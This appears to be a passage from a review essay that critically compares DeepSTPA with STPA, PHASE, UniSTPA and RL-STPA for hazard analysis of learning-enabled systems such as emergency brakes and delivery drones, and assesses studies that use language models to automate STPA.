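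This is a good defence of the findings, but it weakens the case for a new kind of control action. If the label makes little difference, an analyst could examine the inside of the network during the ordinary search for causes and reach the same requirements. The claim that STPA's four types are complete also does not apply to layers, because it is about the commands a controller can give.

The analysis also has a practical limit, because people need to know what a part of a system is supposed to do before they can analyse it. The two controllers inside the brake computer have stated responsibilities, but nobody assigned a task to the 50-unit middle layer of the braking network built by Chae and colleagues. An analyst could question the layer's size but could not say what a wrong output from it would be.

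Qi, Conmy and colleagues had already restricted this approach in HILLS. They treated layers individually only in models with up to five layers, and grouped the layers of larger models into blocks by function, such as feature extraction and object detection. They also expected problems to be easier to fix at the higher levels, so a team that had already dealt with every hazard could stop before examining the model's internals. Kou, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *UniSTPA*, also divide a driving model into modules for perception, navigation, and prediction and planning. An analyst can say what it means for a perception module to miss a pedestrian, then look for the data or design choice that made this likely.

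## Does DeepSTPA find more than STPA, and what have later methods done?

Qi and colleagues conclude that DeepSTPA is more effective than STPA for learning-enabled systems. Their evidence is a single comparison, in which they rated the two methods on six attributes. They compared their own DeepSTPA analysis of the braking network built by Chae and colleagues with an ordinary STPA of an emergency brake from Sun, Li and Zio's *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (2021).

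| Attribute | STPA | DeepSTPA |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies hazards | Partially | Comprehensively |
| Identifies causes of hazards | Partially | Comprehensively |
| Types of causal factor | Hardware, software | Hardware, software, machine-learning model |
| Lifecycle phase where it applies | Operation | Development and operation |
| Time and cost | Low | High |
| Complexity and difficulty | Low | High |

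The ratings are the authors' own judgements. They did not count hazards, ask outside analysts to try either method, or define how much an analysis must cover to move from "partially" to "comprehensively".

### The baseline

Sun, Li and Zio instead wanted to know how well four methods would suit engineers working on self-driving cars. They applied each to the same emergency brake. The methods were HAZOP, STPA, failure mode and effects analysis (which starts from the ways each part can fail) and the functional resonance analysis method (which studies how normal variation in several activities can combine into an accident). They judged suitability using a model from research on why people adopt new technology, which considers how useful people expect a tool to be and how much effort it takes. Qi and colleagues kept only some of Sun, Li and Zio's attributes.

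Because Sun, Li and Zio kept the brake the same, they could attribute differences in the results to the methods, or at least to how well the analysts used them. In the DeepSTPA comparison, the method and the analysts both changed, and the brake probably did too. The abstract of the earlier study describes a brake that detects objects with sensors, warns the driver and applies a calculated deceleration, but it doesn't mention a learned component. If that brake had none, the extra type of causal factor credited to DeepSTPA may be due only to the difference between the two brakes.

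The baseline analysis was also incomplete. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), which uses the same baseline, notes that it omits the last two steps of STPA, the causal scenarios and the safety requirements. An analysis without those steps is unlikely to cover causes more than partially. The DeepSTPA paper gives causes for only one of its own five unsafe control actions, the wrong Q-value, and says that a fuller list would need experts in deep reinforcement learning. The published example is therefore not comprehensive, and "comprehensively" describes what Qi, Zhao and colleagues expect the method to deliver.

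The rating that limits STPA to operation describes how most people use it, but two of the surveyed papers had already modelled development.

### More control actions, more entries

Qi and colleagues call their result "non-surprising", since DeepSTPA models more control actions and each can lead to more unsafe control actions, causes and requirements. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculate that a small system with 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 causal scenarios, based on four types of unsafe control action and four kinds of scenario for each. At that rate, adding one developer's decision to the diagram can produce up to 4 more unsafe control actions and 16 more scenarios, even if none of them is a fault that the smaller diagram would have missed.

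Ordinary STPA would also find some of the development-stage causes that DeepSTPA finds. Qi and colleagues say that the original STPA cannot identify errors such as an incomplete reward function unless analysts model the development stages. But when Qi, Zhao and colleagues asked ChatGPT for an ordinary STPA of an emergency brake, without mentioning development, its answer listed "insufficient training data for the object detection software" among the causes. This is close to the cause that Kaneko and Yoshioka found without DeepSTPA.

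The DeepSTPA examples support a narrower claim, that there is good reason to include the development stages in the diagram. When the diagram shows a developer giving the reward function to the training process, the analyst has to ask what happens if that function is incomplete. For the braking network, asking this could have exposed the missing penalty for being hit from behind. If the diagram shows only the car in operation, somebody has to think of the reward function unprompted. The comparison doesn't show how often drawing the development stages uncovers a hazard that competent analysts would otherwise miss.

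### Drawing development without a new method

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) suggests that analysts can use ordinary STPA to diagram stages such as data collection and model development. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon followed Leveson and Thomas's handbook in three case studies: a linear regression model that warns of sepsis in premature babies, a reinforcement learning system that doses insulin, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They drew nine control diagrams, including some of these stages. They found that STPA's main concepts and steps "readily apply" with a few adaptations, which they published as a guideline called PHASE.

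Most of the adaptation was in the first step, where they widened the list of losses to include things like privacy and creativity. The diagrams needed less change. In the diagram for the sepsis data, the controllers of the dataset are the hospital database manager and the teams that collect and process the records. One unsafe control action is the processing team selecting variables that already reflect doctors' suspicions of sepsis. A model trained on such variables could do well on past records but be useless on the ward, where it is supposed to raise the alarm before a doctor suspects sepsis.

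This is the kind of development error that DeepSTPA was designed to catch, and the entry has a proper controller and a proper action. Rismani and colleagues do not cite the DeepSTPA paper, so their work independently supports DeepSTPA's first extension, into the lifecycle. Their work is less favourable to the second extension, because they point out that developers control a model's architecture and data but not what the model learns. They conclude that this limits how far analysts can draw a system boundary around the model itself.

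Their evidence is also limited. The lead author carried out all three analyses, with checks by the co-authors and subject experts, and nobody analysed the same systems by another method. Four graduate students pilot-tested the guideline.

### UniSTPA: the same two extensions

Kou and colleagues published UniSTPA in May 2025. Like DeepSTPA, it extends the control structure across the lifecycle and into the model. They apply it to a highway driving function that steers, accelerates and brakes by itself but can ask the driver to take over. They list 14 representative unsafe control actions across five stages.

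| Stage | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | 2 | The scenes omit cars weaving between lanes where ramps join the highway |
| Data preparation | 3 | The map lacks temporary speed limits at roadworks |
| Training | 4 | Optimisation favours efficient cruising over safe merging |
| Verification | 2 | The validator misses conflicting trajectories in dense, fast traffic |
| Deployment | 3 | The car leaves the conditions it was designed for and does not prompt the driver |

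Eleven of the 14 entries arise before deployment, and Kou and colleagues argue that an analyst who looked only at operation would have missed most of the list. But they did not run such an analysis, and they chose the entries to illustrate UniSTPA's wider coverage, so the proportion doesn't measure how much an ordinary STPA would miss.

They do follow their examples further than the DeepSTPA paper does. In one example, the trained perception module fails to detect small obstacles, such as debris on the road. They give three possible causes: too few examples in the training data, poor labelling of small objects, and a network architecture that is bad at extracting the features of small moving targets. They require a dedicated dataset with its own labelling standard to address the first two, and an architecture that extracts features at several scales to address the third.

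According to the abstract, the analysis takes place "within the model's internal layers", but it goes no deeper than whole modules. It still found a fault in the network's architecture, which weakens the case for analysing the layers one by one.

UniSTPA also specifies how developers should learn from the car's operation. Monitors in the car check its motion, perception and planned trajectory. If they detect a problem, the car can ask the driver to take over, reduce its performance, activate further functions or shut the system down. Developers then use the monitors' records to improve the training or add test scenarios. Kou and colleagues describe this design but report no trial of it.

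The UniSTPA paper cites the DeepSTPA paper only once, to support a general remark that safety analysis methods have become a focus of research. A few sentences later, it says that all current methods treat deep learning models as black boxes, which overlooks DeepSTPA's proposal to look inside them. It does not compare the two methods, so it is unclear whether UniSTPA finds anything that DeepSTPA would not.

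### RL-STPA: divide the mission and test it

*RL-STPA*, published in April 2026, takes the opposite view, that analysts cannot break a learned policy down into control elements because the logic behind any one action is spread across the network. It therefore leaves the network whole and divides its mission into phases. For its example, a small drone that delivers packages in a forest, the phases are takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. Analysts name the unsafe control actions for each phase, then look for their causes by running the drone in simulation under increasingly difficult conditions.

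In the researchers' obstacle-avoidance tests, the drone got past a single tree in all 20 baseline episodes without wind. It succeeded 95% of the time at a wind speed of 4.5 metres per second, 55% at 9 and 40% at 18. With a cluster of three trees and no wind, it succeeded 90% of the time. None of the other methods discussed here has produced measurements like these. A developer can act on them immediately, for example by limiting the wind speed in which the drone may fly.

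The researchers are too generous in concluding that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to those it trained in, with wind of up to 4.5 metres per second. Their first safety constraint is that the drone must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles, but it broke that constraint even in the baseline episodes, all of which they counted as successes. Twenty successes out of 20 are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

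The tests show when the drone fails, but the researchers still had to infer what in its development caused the failures. They concluded that training had included too little wind, so they added training stages at each wind level and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. They do not report how the retrained drone performed. An improvement would be good evidence for their diagnosis, of a kind a control diagram alone cannot provide.

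*RL-STPA* lists the DeepSTPA paper in its references but does not discuss it. Nobody appears to have combined the two methods, though analysts could use DeepSTPA to identify suspect development decisions and then check those decisions with tests in simulation.

### Can language models reduce the cost?

Qi and colleagues rate the effort STPA requires as low and DeepSTPA's as high, while Kou and colleagues rate both STPA and UniSTPA as high. Neither team reports hours, so the ratings are only a rough guide, but a method that increases the number of control actions will clearly take longer. Several researchers have tried using large language models for part of the work.

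Qi, Zhao and colleagues made an early attempt, first posted in April 2023 and published in a journal in 2025. They used ChatGPT to find unsafe control actions for an emergency brake and for a system that manages electricity demand, then compared the results with published analyses by human experts. They tried three ways of working:

- When they requested a whole analysis at once, ChatGPT missed some of the experts' entries. For the brake, it missed two of the four listed for the braking command: braking when there is no risk of collision, and braking for too long or too short a time.
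- When they prompted it step by step without reviewing its answers, it found everything in the experts' lists and more.
- When experts reviewed each answer before asking the next question, it found the most.

The best results thus came from the scheme that required the most time and skill from the experts. The study did not measure how long they would have taken without ChatGPT, so it cannot show that ChatGPT saved any effort.

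Two further experiments are relevant to larger diagrams such as DeepSTPA's. In the first, the team asked about 54 control actions taken from diagrams of low, medium and high complexity, and found no significant difference in the number or proportion of correct answers. This is mildly encouraging, but only five of the control actions came from the simplest diagrams, and the result does not rule out a difference of two correct entries per control action in either direction.

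In the second, they asked ChatGPT about 38 control actions, using three kinds of prompt. A prompt that spelled out the parts of an unsafe control action raised the proportion of correct answers by about 9 percentage points over a plain question. But it produced 1.5 fewer correct entries per control action than a general-purpose prompt that told ChatGPT to act as a safety expert. The more accurate prompt is not necessarily better, because an engineer can delete a wrong entry in seconds but may not notice a missing one.

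Later results appear stronger. Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the aircraft brake control diagram from Leveson and Thomas's handbook. Reviewers judged 39 of its 50 unsafe control actions and 49 of its 50 causal scenarios correct and useful. The team reports that two earlier evaluations found at most about half of such outputs correct.

The 98% score for scenarios is doubtful. The prompt included hazards from unrelated examples in the handbook, and 22 of the 50 scenarios addressed those hazards. One described a communication error that stops a satellite from collecting scientific data, although the system being analyzed was an aircraft's brakes. The team had defined a scenario as incorrect if it was unrelated to the system or its environment, or if it reflected a hallucination, yet the reviewers marked all 22 as correct and useful. Counting them as incorrect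 lowers the score to 54%. The handbook is also public, so the model may have seen the aircraft brake example during training.

Kaya, Bovell and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Google's Gemini carry out STPA on their own and found weaknesses in both, though ChatGPT generally did better. Models have improved considerably since these studies, and stronger models do this work better. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, asked models to analyse the design of an STPA tool and checked how many of its 29 safety principles they recovered. A pair of models that included Claude Opus 4.8, a recent Anthropic model, recovered 26, while a weaker pair recovered 15.

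To keep the model from skipping cases, the tool's code creates four slots for each control action in the diagram, one for each type of unsafe control action. The model must either fill each slot or give a reason why that type does not apply. With models from five vendors, the tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. It also checks the output for common faults, such as references to unverified safety standards and requirements too vague to test.

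Comparing two such lists was difficult. Tetteh and colleagues at first matched entries by their identifiers, and the tool reported total disagreement between models that had given the same controllers different names. A second technique, which matched entries by shared words, still gave match rates 43 to 61 percentage points lower than matching by meaning. Counting the hazards found by STPA and DeepSTPA would raise the same problem, and the matching rule could determine which method appeared to find more.

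The slots also cover only what is in the diagram, which this tool's language model generates freely. If the diagram shows only the car on the road, the tool can fill every slot without addressing who chose the training data.
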